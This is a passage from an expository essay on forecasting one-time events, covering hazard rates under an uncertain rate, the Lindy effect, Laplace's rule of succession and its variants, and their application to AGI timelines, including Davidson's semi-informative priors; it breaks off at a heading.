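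| Years passed | Chance of the event before year 10 | Chance in the coming year | Median remaining time | Mean remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6% | 8.3 years | 47 years |
| 3 | 51% | 7% | 6.8 years | 54 years |
| 5 | 43% | 9% | 18 years | 61 years |
| 9 | 13% | 13% | 56 years | 88 years |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 69 years | 100 years |

Until year 10, the two columns of chances are the same as those for a desk with ten drawers and a 60% chance of holding the letter. After five years without the event, the survival function S is 0.70, so the median date is when S falls to half of that, 0.35. The long wait contributes 0.40 to S at year 10, and this contribution then shrinks by 1% a year, so it takes a little over 13 more years to fall to 0.35. The median date is therefore in year 23, 18 years away.

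The median wait shrinks at first. For the first three years and four months, more than half the remaining probability lies before year 10, so the median date does too. After that, the median date lies beyond year 10, where the hazard rate is only 1% a year, and the wait grows. In year 5, when the current hazard rate is 8.6%, the median date is moving later at a rate of 8.6 years per year. If the 40% had stood for "never", there would be no median date after the first three years and four months.

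Like the railway forecaster, she has kept her original forecast and only ruled out the years that passed. Her median rose from 8 years to 69 in a decade, so an observer who saw only the medians might think she had abandoned that forecast. Changes this large are normal for anyone who expects an event either soon or not for a long time.

The median is also a poor guide to what she should prepare for. Over the first nine years, the median wait grows from 8 to 56 years, while the chance of the event in the coming year more than doubles. If she prepared less as the median grew, she would be least prepared when the event was most likely. In year 5, her median date is year 23, but she gives the event a 43% chance in the next five years and a 7% chance in the thirteen years after that.

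Small disagreements about the chance that the event happens soon can produce large disagreements about the median wait. If two forecasters agree about the long tail, but one gives the next ten years a 55% chance and the other 45%, their medians are 9 years and almost 20. A forecaster whose median starts at 8.3 years has the same median whether the later wait averages 50 years or 1,000. After ten years without the event, those two tails give median remaining waits of 35 years and 693. Such a forecaster tells people more by giving the chance that the event happens within the window, and what she expects if it does not, than by giving a single date.

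Stating both at the start also makes it harder to extend the window later without giving a reason. If the event hasn't happened by year 10, it has only about a 10% chance of happening in the next ten years under her original forecast. She can still raise that to 60%, but only if she learned something during the decade besides the fact that the event didn't happen.

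## Waiting when the rate is unknown

The forecaster with the ten-year window gave the later years a hazard rate of exactly 1%. People who forecast one-time events rarely know the rate so precisely. They may think the rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom, but have only a rough idea of its value. Their expected wait then grows with every year that passes without the event, even though the rate itself has not changed.

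Suppose an atom is equally likely to be isotope A, whose atoms decay after 5 years on average, or isotope B, whose atoms decay after 50. The hazard rate is 20% a year for A and 2% for B, and the mean wait for the decay is 0.5×5 + 0.5×50 = 27.5 years.

Ten years later the atom has not decayed. An atom of A lasts that long with probability e^(−2), or 13.5%, and an atom of B with probability e^(−0.2), or 81.9%. The odds started even and are now about 6 to 1 in favour of B. The mean remaining time is 0.142×5 + 0.858×50 = 43.6 years.

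| Years without a decay | Probability of isotope B | Hazard rate | Median remaining time | Mean remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 9.0 years | 27.5 years |
| 5 | 71% | 7.2% | 18.3 years | 37.0 years |
| 10 | 86% | 4.6% | 27.1 years | 43.6 years |
| 20 | 97% | 2.5% | 33.3 years | 48.8 years |
| 40 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 34.6 years | 50.0 years |

The atom is as stable after 40 years as it was at the start. Someone who knew its decay rate would have given the same mean wait throughout, either 5 years or 50. The hazard rate in the table is an average of the two possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, and it falls because the lower rate becomes more probable the longer the atom goes without decaying.

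A forecaster who replaces an uncertain rate with its average will expect the event too early. Here the average rate is 11% a year, and a constant rate of 11% implies a mean wait of only 9.1 years. The mean wait is actually longer because the low rate accounts for most of it, even though it adds little to the average rate. A forecaster who uses only the average will also miss the reason to revise her forecast as the years pass.

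### Why the hazard rate falls

With any number of possible rates λ, the forecaster's hazard rate h(t) is their average, with each one weighted by its starting probability times e^(−λt), the chance of no event so far. Differentiating that average gives

h′(t) = −(variance of λ, given no event by time t).

The two isotopes' rates each lie 9 percentage points from their average, so the initial variance is 0.09² = 0.0081, and the hazard rate initially falls by about 0.8 percentage points a year. It keeps falling as long as the forecaster is at all unsure of the rate.

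*A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) credits the general result to a 1963 note by Frank Proschan. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes his data, which covered the air-conditioning systems of 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. A constant failure rate seemed to fit each aircraft acceptably on its own. When he pooled the intervals between failures from all the aircraft, the rate appeared to fall, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.007 against the hypothesis that every aircraft had the same constant rate. The long intervals in the pool came mostly from the aircraft with reliable systems, but an engineer who saw only the pooled data could easily have concluded that air conditioners improve with use. A single aircraft has far fewer failures than the pool, so a modest trend within one aircraft would be easy to miss.

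### A gamma distribution over rates

Two possible rates are too few for most forecasts. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to spread belief over all positive rates. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), where a sets the shape and b, measured in years, sets the scale. The average rate is a/b, so for a given a, a larger b means lower rates.

After t years without the event, the forecaster multiplies this density by e^(−λt), which leaves a as it was and turns b into b + t. Nicholas Dorsch (2026), in a blog post on the Lindy effect, calls this the "just add the age" trick. It gives

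S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a,

hazard rate = a/(b + t),

mean remaining time = (b + t)/(a − 1), if a is greater than 1,

median remaining time = (b + t)(2^(1/a) − 1).

If a = 3 and b = 20, the average rate is 15% a year. The mean remaining wait is 10 years at the start, and each year without the event adds six months to it, so it is 15 years after ten years and 30 after forty. The median remaining wait grows from 5.2 years to 15.6 over those forty years.

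A second forecaster has a = 300 and b = 2,000. Her average rate is also 15%, but she is nearly certain of it. Her mean wait is 6.7 years, and ten years without the event lengthen it by only 12 days. Ord makes a similar point about human lifespans. Life tables cover millions of people, so one more person reaching a certain age hardly changes the estimated mortality rates. There is no such table for an event that has never happened, so years without it change the estimated rate much more.

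If a is 1 or less, the mean wait is infinite, because the forecaster gives so much probability to rates close to zero. The median wait is still finite and grows in proportion to b + t.

### Two versions of the Lindy effect

With a gamma prior, the expected remaining wait grows by the same amount every year that the event does not happen, which is a form of the Lindy effect. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York restaurant. In a talk at Google, Taleb (2019) said that out-of-work actors at the restaurant noticed that a play that had run for 200 days could expect another 200, and a play that had run for 1,000 days another 1,000. Albert Goldman used the name in "Lindy's Law", a 1964 magazine article about comedians' careers. In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used it for the rule that, however much work a person has produced, they will on average produce as much again. Ord is unsure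 whether Goldman and Mandelbrot were describing the same thing.

Writers still disagree about how to define the Lindy effect. In the broad sense, it is any tendency of the remaining time to grow with age, and a hazard rate that keeps falling is enough to produce it. Taleb's stated definition uses this sense. In the narrow sense, the remaining time equals the age or a fixed multiple of it, which is true at every age only for a Pareto distribution.

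The formula m′(t) = h(t)m(t) − 1 shows why. If the mean remaining time is always p times the age, then m(t) = pt and m′(t) = p. Solving for the hazard rate gives h(t) = (1 + 1/p)/t, which is that of a Pareto distribution with exponent α = 1 + 1/p. Setting p = 1 gives the exponent of 2 in the earlier Pareto forecast. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to detectable signs of alien technology, derives the same distribution and requires an exponent above 2. That exponent belongs to the probability density and is one higher than α, the exponent of the survival function.

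If the median remaining time, rather than the mean, is always q times the age, the survival function must halve between time t and time (1 + q)t. For a power law with exponent α, this requires (1 + q)^α = 2, so α must be 1 when q = 1.

The forecast depends on the exponent. A book that has been in print for 40 years has a 25% chance of lasting another 40 if α = 2, and a 50% chance if α = 1. Taleb (2011), in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, uses the mean remaining life and calls an exponent of 2 "reasonable", without giving data for it. In *Antifragile*, which popularized the effect, he also writes that each year survived "doubles the additional life expectancy". That cannot be right, since in his own example ten more years in print add only ten years to the forecast.

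In the gamma model, the exponent is the shape a. The mean remaining time is b + t when a = 2, and the median is b + t when a = 1. Once the wait t is long compared with b, both are close to t, as in the two narrow versions. Choosing between the versions therefore means deciding how much probability to give to very low rates.

### Ord's uniform prior

Ord starts from Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance that an unbroken run of results will end on the next trial, and asks what happens in continuous time. He assumes that the hazard rate k is constant and equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum K. Averaging the survival function e^(−kt) over those rates gives

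S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

The exponential term soon becomes negligible, which leaves S(t) ≈ 1/(Kt) and a hazard rate of about 1/t. S(t) then has the tail of a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, so the median remaining time approaches the time already waited.

If K is 50% a year, for example, the median wait is 3.2 years at the start. After ten years without the event, it is another 10.1 years, and after twenty, another 20.0. By then the value of K hardly matters, because twenty years without the event have ruled out most of the high rates.

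The mean wait is infinite from the first day. Ord does not think this makes the model useless, since a mean is only a summary that nobody ever observes. But he warns that such a mean depends entirely on waits far longer than any on record, which some unforeseen development might cut short. This affects the median less, though he also advises caution about extreme percentiles.

A uniform prior over rates favours short waits, though it may seem neutral. With K at 50%, there is a one-half chance that the rate is above 25% a year, which means a mean wait of under four years, and only a 2% chance that the mean wait is more than a century. A uniform prior over mean waits from 0 to 100 years could equally be called neutral, yet it rules out every rate below 1% a year. Ord shows that the wait also grows under many other priors, provided they allow rates arbitrarily close to zero. The growth is therefore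 a fairly robust result, but the exact match between median and age depends on the prior.

### Whether the thing changes or the observer learns

Taleb's explanation is about the thing itself. *Antifragile* describes things that grow stronger from shocks, and it says that an item's robustness is proportional to its life. For Ord, the change can be entirely in what the observer believes. The atom in the box stays the same, while the observer becomes more confident that it was stable from the start.

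The two explanations can lead to the same forecast, but they differ on what has changed. Suppose researchers have failed for thirty years to make a certain device. On an explanation like Taleb's, the device has become less likely to be made over those years, perhaps because sceptical funders have closed laboratories. On Ord's, the device is as hard to make as it always was, and we have learned that it is harder than we thought.

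Taleb's own account is less one-sided than this contrast suggests. Ord quotes his remark in *Antifragile* that technologies prone to ageing "are already dead", which is an argument about selection. Taleb has also proposed the model in which robustness drifts at random until it hits a floor, in a paper that the *Official Research Biography of Nassim Nicholas Taleb* lists under 2026. In that model, long survival is evidence that a thing is robust now, but does not make it robust. In the Google talk, Taleb said that successive generations of mathematicians had produced completely different models of the effect, all of which worked, and that the effect does not hold in every domain.

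Taleb says that the Lindy effect applies to things without a natural limit on their lifespan, which he calls non-perishable. Ord offers counterexamples that are as perishable as humans. Many insects, frogs and grasses produce large numbers of young, most of which die early, so the survivors can expect longer remaining lives than the newborn, at least until old age. Taleb's notes also model perishable things with an exponential distribution, which is odd because their expected remaining life would then never change, and he says elsewhere that it shrinks with age.

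Ord separates an *empirical* Lindy effect, which appears in recorded lifetimes, from an *epistemic* one, which appears in a person's beliefs. Proschan's pooled data on air conditioners show the empirical kind. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) also found it in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. The longer a fact had stood, the less likely a newer one was to replace it. A log-normal distribution fitted the lifetimes best, and its hazard rate rose at first but fell over most of the observed range. The paper attributes this pattern to a mixture of entities whose facts go out of date at different speeds.

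An effect observed in a group need not hold for its members. Taleb says it applies at every level, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Ord replies that it holds for radioactive isotopes as a group but not for any single isotope. To find out whether individual things are becoming more robust, researchers would have to inspect them one by one or run the same one repeatedly, as happened with the aircraft air conditioners.

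An event that can happen only once has no recorded lifetimes to compare, and the trial cannot be repeated. The change in the expected wait can only reflect a change in what the forecaster knows, and no experiment can refute it. A critic can still question her prior or her assumption that the hazard rate is constant.

### When the effect weakens or disappears

The effect fades if the forecaster is sure that the rate is above some floor. In the example of the two isotopes, the rate can't be below 2% a year, so the mean remaining time levels off at 50 years. With a floor of 1%, it could never exceed 100 years. The same arithmetic applies to discounting, the practice in economics of giving less weight to later benefits. Ord notes that Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that the effective discount rate declines over time if the right constant rate is uncertain. In both cases the average rate approaches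 the lowest rate that is still possible.

The effect can persist even when the hazard rate rises over time. Suppose the rate is kt^β, where β is known and k is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to K. The hazard accumulated by time t is kt^(β+1)/(β + 1), and averaging over k gives a survival function with a Pareto tail, which eventually falls as 1/t^(β+1). Each year without the event is evidence that k is small, and in the long run this evidence outweighs the known rise in the hazard rate.

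If the hazard rate rises exponentially, doubling every d years, the survival function eventually halves every d years and the remaining wait stops growing. The table compares the cases after t years without the event, for large t.

| Hazard rate, if its scale were known | Median remaining time | Mean remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | t | infinite |
| Rises in proportion to t | 0.41t | t |
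| Rises in proportion to t² | 0.26t | 0.5t |
| Doubles every d years | d | 1.44d |

If the hazard rate rises in proportion to time, the mean remaining time equals the time already passed, as in Taleb's example of the book. A forecaster could be certain that the event is becoming more likely every year, relative to its chance at the start, and still expect the remaining wait to grow by a year for each year that passes.

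In the opposite case, the hazard rate falls faster than 1/t. Ord points out that the total hazard over all future time is then finite, so the event may never happen. The remaining time may have no mean or median, and the probability that the event never happens rises with each year that passes without it.

### A technology with fast-growing effort

Many inventions attract more researchers and money each year. Suppose each unit of effort has the same unknown chance of producing the invention, with a uniform prior on that chance, like Ord's. The calculation then works as before, with effort in place of years. After a long search without success, the median further effort needed equals the effort already spent.

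If effort is the same every year, the median wait in years also equals the length of the search so far. But if yearly effort doubles every two years, total effort soon does too, so the median remaining wait is two years, whether the search has failed for ten years or forty (the last row of the table, with d = 2). The median date therefore moves one year later for every year that passes without the invention.

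Under that forecast, the search has an even chance of success in each two-year period. The chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 1,000, so a forecaster who sees them should start to doubt the model as well as the rate.

While effort is increasing, each year of failure comes with enough extra effort to keep the median remaining time at 2 years. If the increase stops, the median rises to about 2.9 years, because the effort spent so far amounts to about 2.9 years of work at the current level. After another ten years of level effort without success, it reaches 12.9 years.

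All this depends on how the chance of success responds to effort. If later units of effort achieve less than earlier ones, each doubling of effort might only add a fixed amount to the hazard rate. The rate then rises in proportion to time, even though effort grows exponentially. After twenty years of failure, a forecaster who believes this has a median remaining time of 8.3 years and a mean of 20. A forecaster who agrees about how much effort people have made and how fast it is growing, but thinks every unit counts equally, has a median of 2 years.

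## Laplace's rule for an event that has never happened

Every forecast with an unknown rate depends on the choice of a prior. In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested one for people who know nothing about the rate. He treated the record as a series of trials and assumed that every chance of success per trial, from 0 to 1, was equally likely. The resulting formula, the rule of succession, uses only the number of trials and the number of successes so far, which is zero for a one-time event that has not happened.

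### From a uniform prior to 1/(n + 2)

Let p be the chance of success on each trial. A forecaster who knew p would give n failures in a row a probability of (1 − p)^n. Since she doesn't, she averages over all values of p:

P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same formula, n + 1 failures in a row have probability 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails too, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore

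1/(n + 2).

The same answer follows without calculus. Suppose a computer draws a random number p between 0 and 1. For each trial it draws another number, and the trial succeeds if that number is below p. After n failures, p is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers drawn so far, so the next trial succeeds only if its number is the lowest of all n + 2. The new number is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the chance of success is 1/(n + 2).

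Before the first trial, the chance of success is 1/2. After one failure it is 1/3, and after ten it is 1/12. After n failures, the chance that the next m trials also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls to 1/2 when m = n + 1. The median remaining wait is therefore one trial longer than the run of failures so far, and the mean remaining wait is infinite.

If the record contains s successes, the same method gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

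### The sunrise

Laplace's own example, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation), was the rising of the sun. He dates the start of recorded history to 5,000 years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and puts the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. These odds give a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that tomorrow will be the first day without a sunrise. By the same rule, there is an even chance that the sun will fail to rise at least once in the next 5,000 years.

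Laplace did not believe this. In the next sentence he says the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who knows what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt it. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, suggests that people have ridiculed Laplace more for this calculation than for anything else he wrote, usually without quoting his reservation.

David Hume had already used the sunrise example in 1739, when he wrote that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise only probable would seem ridiculous. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, replied by imagining a person newly arrived in the world who watches the sun set and has no idea whether it will return. Price warned that such calculations assume total ignorance of nature. De Morgan later called the rule's results "merely minima", which other knowledge could raise.

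The rule can also be badly wrong in the other direction because it ignores what else we know. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies it to human life. A ten-year-old has survived ten years out of ten, so the rule gives the child an 11/12 chance of surviving another year. It gives an 80-year-old man a higher chance, 81/82, even though the child is more likely to survive.

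According to Zabell, the rule's main weakness is that it goes from knowing nothing to treating every possible chance of success as equally likely, which gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. John Maynard Keynes asked whether people who know no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic a probability of one half.

### What counts as a trial

A coin toss is an obvious trial, but a quiet stretch of time can count as one trial or as thousands. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have monitored a region for ten years without an earthquake. Architects want to know the chance of another quiet decade. Ada treats the decade as one trial. The chance of an earthquake in the next trial is 1/3, so she answers 2/3. Byron treats each year as a trial and multiplies the chances of ten more quiet years:

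11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or 52%.

Ada and Byron both used Laplace's rule, but they disagree because they began with different priors. Before they had any data, Ada gave a probability of 1/2 that the first decade would pass without the event, and Byron gave 1/11.

| Length of a trial | Chance, before any data, of a quiet first decade | Chance of a second quiet decade after the first |
|---|---|---|
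| Decade | 50% | 67% |
| Year | 9% | 52% |
| Month | 0.8% | 50.2% |
| Day | 0.03% | 50.0% |

With shorter trials, the same prior, meant to express ignorance, implies near certainty that an earthquake will come quickly. A quiet decade removes most of the disagreement because it rules out the high rates that Byron's prior favoured. As the trials get shorter, the probability of an earthquake in the following decade approaches one half.

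### A prior that does not depend on the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil drop the trials and assume a constant but unknown hazard rate λ. They look for a prior density f(λ) that stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or decades. Changing the unit multiplies every rate by some constant c, so the density must satisfy c × f(cλ) = f(λ) for every c. The only solution is f(λ) proportional to 1/λ. This prior gives a rate between 1% and 2% a year the same weight as one between 10% and 20%, because each range covers a doubling.

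There are endlessly many doublings, both toward zero and upward, so the weights add up to infinity and cannot form a probability distribution. Observed events can solve this problem. If S events have occurred in T years, the forecaster can rescale the remaining weights to 100%, and the chance of no event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S).

When S is zero, this formula gives a probability of 1. A period without events rules out high rates but leaves infinite weight on rates near zero. A forecaster who took the formula literally would be certain, after one afternoon without an earthquake, that none will ever come.

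Sevilla and Erdil therefore add a "virtual success", which means calculating as if the record held one event. The chance of no event in the next t years is then

1/(1 + t/T).

After ten years without the event, the probability of another ten years without it is one half, whatever unit of time is used. Gott's formula for predicting from age alone gives the same probability.

Adding the virtual success multiplies the prior by λ, which turns 1/λ into a constant. The result is Ord's uniform prior on the hazard rate with the maximum removed. This prior no longer gives equal weight to each doubling of the rate, so a rate between 10% and 20% gets ten times the weight of one between 1% and 2%. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that this makes low rates artificially unlikely. They warn that the rule works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

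They offer two other arguments for the formula. One is that Laplace's rule approaches the formula as the trials get shorter, as the table shows for a second decade. The other uses a restricted form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express. In their version, the prior probability that the event comes at step k falls as 1/k², which gives the same chance of a further wait.

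Neither argument shows that one is the right number of virtual successes. Independence from the unit of time doesn't show this either, because with v virtual successes the formula becomes (1 + t/T)^(−v), which depends only on the ratio of t to T for any v.

The choice matters less when real events are on record than for an event that has never happened, where the virtual success is the only success in the calculation. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile will have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more from mid-2022 until 2030. Without a virtual success, they get 38% from the three such earthquakes since 2010 and 44% from the fourteen since 1906. Adding a virtual success would lower the first figure to 23%, but the second only to 42%.

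### AGI in 2026 and in 1957

Historians often date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have since passed without AGI, if we set aside the view that it has already arrived. With one trial per year, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 10/81, or 12.3%, that AGI arrives in the next ten years. The time-invariant rule gives 10/80, or 12.5%. Even with one trial per decade, Laplace's rule gives 11%. The median remaining wait is about 70 years.

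A forecaster in 1957, with one year of failure behind her, would have got very different results.

| Year | Next year, Laplace (yearly trials) | Next year, time-invariant | Next ten years, Laplace (yearly trials) | Next ten years, time-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 33% | 50% | 83% | 91% |
| 1966 | 8.3% | 9.1% | 48% | 50% |
| 1986 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 24% | 25% |
| 2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

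Laplace's rule gives AGI a chance of between a third and a half of arriving in 1958, higher than people in 1957 had reason to give it. Computers were slow and scarce, and people knew that difficult inventions usually take longer than two years. The rule's uniform prior leaves out this knowledge, and the forecast for 1958 comes almost entirely from that prior because one year of failure is weak evidence. When such knowledge is available, Sevilla and Erdil recommend Tom Davidson's method, which replaces the uniform prior with one based on comparable cases.

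By 2026, seventy years of failure have ruled out most of the high rates, and the length of a trial barely matters. But those failures don't determine how a forecaster should divide her belief among the low rates. The time-invariant rule gives a 6.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years with half a virtual success, and 23% with two. The two rules in the last row of the table agree closely, but this is weak support for 12% because both start from nearly the same assumption about low rates.

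The forecast also depends on the starting date. Someone who thinks AGI only became a realistic prospect in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would count 14 years without success. The time-invariant rule then gives a 42% chance for the next ten years, but she would need to explain why the failures before 2012 don't count.

The rule also ignores what the event is. Consider a harder goal, AGI that has also run a car factory for a year without human help. That hasn't happened in seventy years either, so the rule gives it the same 12.5%, and the same chance as AGI over every other period. The harder goal cannot come before AGI, so if the two have equal chances over every period, the forecaster must be certain that they will arrive at the same moment. She can avoid this only by using the rule for one of them and other knowledge for the other.

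Mathematical conjectures can be used to test the rule, because each can be solved for the first time only once and many have been open for decades. Nuño Sempere, in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, collected 206 unsolved conjectures and the years in which mathematicians proposed them. He calculated 90% ranges from their ages alone, of 6 to 16 solutions within three years and 23 to 40 within ten. A count far outside these ranges would be evidence against using the rule for conjectures, and a count inside them would be some evidence for it. But as a commenter pointed out, the chances of different conjectures being solved are correlated, so the test is more like one observation than 206. It would also provide little evidence about AGI, where the effort has grown enormously since 1956.

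### Haldane's reserve for "never"

Laplace's rule and the time-invariant rule both imply that the event is certain to happen eventually. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of m further failures after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls to zero as m grows, however large n is.

Mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception. Laplace's rule still implies that an endless search would be certain to find one, which is hard to accept. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a remedy that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1932. He assigned a probability k to the chance per trial being exactly zero and, like Laplace, spread the rest evenly over the other values.

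If the event is impossible, n failures are certain. Otherwise they have probability 1/(n + 1), as in Laplace's rule. The failures therefore multiply the odds in favour of "never" by n + 1, and its probability becomes

(n + 1)k / (nk + 1).

The chance of success on the next trial is

(1 − k) / ((n + 2)(nk + 1)).

Haldane's paper has 1 instead of 1 − k in the numerator of the second formula, an error that Wagenmakers and colleagues corrected. The error is easy to see when k = 1, because the chance should then be zero. When k = 1/2, the corrected formula reduces to 1/(n + 2)², the square of Laplace's answer.

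Applied to AGI with yearly trials from 1956, Haldane's variant gives these results:

| Probability reserved for "never" | "Never" after 10 years | "Never" after 70 years | AGI within the next 10 years, after 10 years | AGI within the next 10 years, after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0% | 0% | 48% | 12.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 42% | 43% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 55% | 89% | 21% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 92% | 98.6% | 4% | 0.2% |

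Haldane noted that as failures accumulate, the probability of "never" tends to 1, "however small be the value of k", where k is the prior probability that the event never happens (quoted in Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015, *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*). If k is 1%, the median remaining wait after seventy years without the event is about 430 years, compared with 71 under Laplace's rule. If the failures continue past year 98, "never" becomes more likely than not, so there is no median date.

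Haldane's "never" means that the event was impossible from the start. Seventy years of failed research are not evidence that a catastrophe or a ban will prevent AGI, so a forecaster has to estimate those risks separately.

Haldane gave Goldbach's conjecture as one case where we should assign some probability to "never". Another was the belief that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1, which very large samples seemed to support. He presented the paper in December 1931, the same winter that Harold Urey and his colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01, which showed that the belief was false.

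For AGI, the probability of "never" rises so much largely because of the prior that Haldane borrowed from Laplace. If AGI is possible, that prior gives seventy straight failures a probability of only 1 in 71, so the failures look like strong evidence that it is impossible. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version with a lower chance of early success. If AGI is possible but had only a 1% chance of arriving in the first year, their formula gives seventy failures a probability of 59%, so the failures are much weaker evidence. An initial 10% probability of "never" then rises to 16% instead of 89%. A forecaster who thought early success less likely in 1956 would therefore now give AGI a higher chance of arriving in the next ten years, 4.7% instead of 1.4%.

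## Borrowing a rate from other technologies

Laplace's rule gave AGI far too high a chance in 1957 because it leaves out the common knowledge that ambitious research takes a long time. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, keeps the rule's structure but takes the starting probability from the record of other inventions and discoveries.

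He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned each year only how much effort and computing power went into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. He asks what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

### From 1/2 to 1/X

Anyone who applies Laplace's rule to AGI has to make four choices, which Davidson treats as separate inputs:

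- the start date, from which failures begin to count;
- the trial, which may be a year or some amount of effort;
- the first-trial probability, which is 1/2 in Laplace's rule;
- the number of virtual successes, which is one in Laplace's rule and sets how fast failures lower the estimate.

If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there is one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

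1/(X + n),

and the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(X + n + m − 1).

With X = 2, these are Laplace's formulas. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 makes the same forecasts as one who started at 1/2 and then watched 298 failures. Her knowledge of other inventions therefore has the same effect as a longer record of failure. The table applies the formulas to AGI, with one trial a year from 1956.

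| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures | Median remaining time at the start | Median remaining time after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% | 1 year | 71 years |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 99 years | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 299 years | 369 years |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 999 years | 1,069 years |

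Seventy years of failure cut the estimated chance of success within ten years from 91% to 12% for a forecaster who began with Laplace's prior, but only from 3.2% to 2.6% for one who began with a first-year chance of 1/300. The second forecaster had given those seventy failures a probability of 81%, so they changed her estimate little. Halving a starting chance of 1/X takes X failures.

Under these formulas, researchers' long failure to build AGI can't by itself bring the chance of AGI in the next ten years below 12%. People sometimes argue from that failure that AGI must be far away, but a chance as low as 1% also requires having thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. That view may be reasonable, but it has to be defended on grounds other than the failures.

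For any value of X, the median remaining time grows by one year for every year that passes without the event, and the mean is infinite, as under Laplace's rule.

### The start date and the virtual successes

If the chance of success starts at 1/X, then with v virtual successes the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(X + n/v). Fewer virtual successes mean less confidence in the starting estimate, so the chance falls faster. For example, after a century of failure, a yearly chance that started at 1/100 falls to 1/1100 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/200 with one, and only to 1/110 with ten.

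Davidson thinks the first of these updates is too large and the last too small. If the yearly chance were 1/100, a century of failure would have a probability of about 37%, which is only mildly surprising. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of AGI by 2036, as judged at the end of 2020, only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

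The start date matters about as little when the starting estimate is low. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the same chance from 4.2% to 4.8%. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance rises from 12% to 19%, because the later start leaves out failures that had substantially lowered the estimate.

One could also argue that people have always tried to automate their work, and start the count in 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, the chance by 2036 then falls to 0.2%. Davidson also weighted the years by world population, by economic growth and by technological progress. With these weightings, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 is about 3%.

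### Choosing the first-trial probability

We still need X, which matters most and can't be estimated from the record of failure. Davidson tried to estimate it from four reference classes, which are sets of similar cases from which to borrow a rate.

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
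| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | If each had a high chance, the world should expect an implausible number of breakthroughs | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two such changes in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate at which mathematicians settle them | About 1/170 | Least |

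A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of success within a century, and 1/50 gives an even chance within about fifty years. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

With yearly trials from 1956, his range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, and the central value gives 4.2%. Epoch AI's summary of the report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 4% would give a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

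The list of eleven successes is a biased sample because it leaves out the research fields that never reached their goals. Davidson tried to allow for this in the conservative reading. A better sample would start from the goals that fields announced and count how many they reached. Davidson suggests testing the whole method in a similar way, by collecting the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter and checking how well the method would have forecast them.

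### Counting effort instead of years

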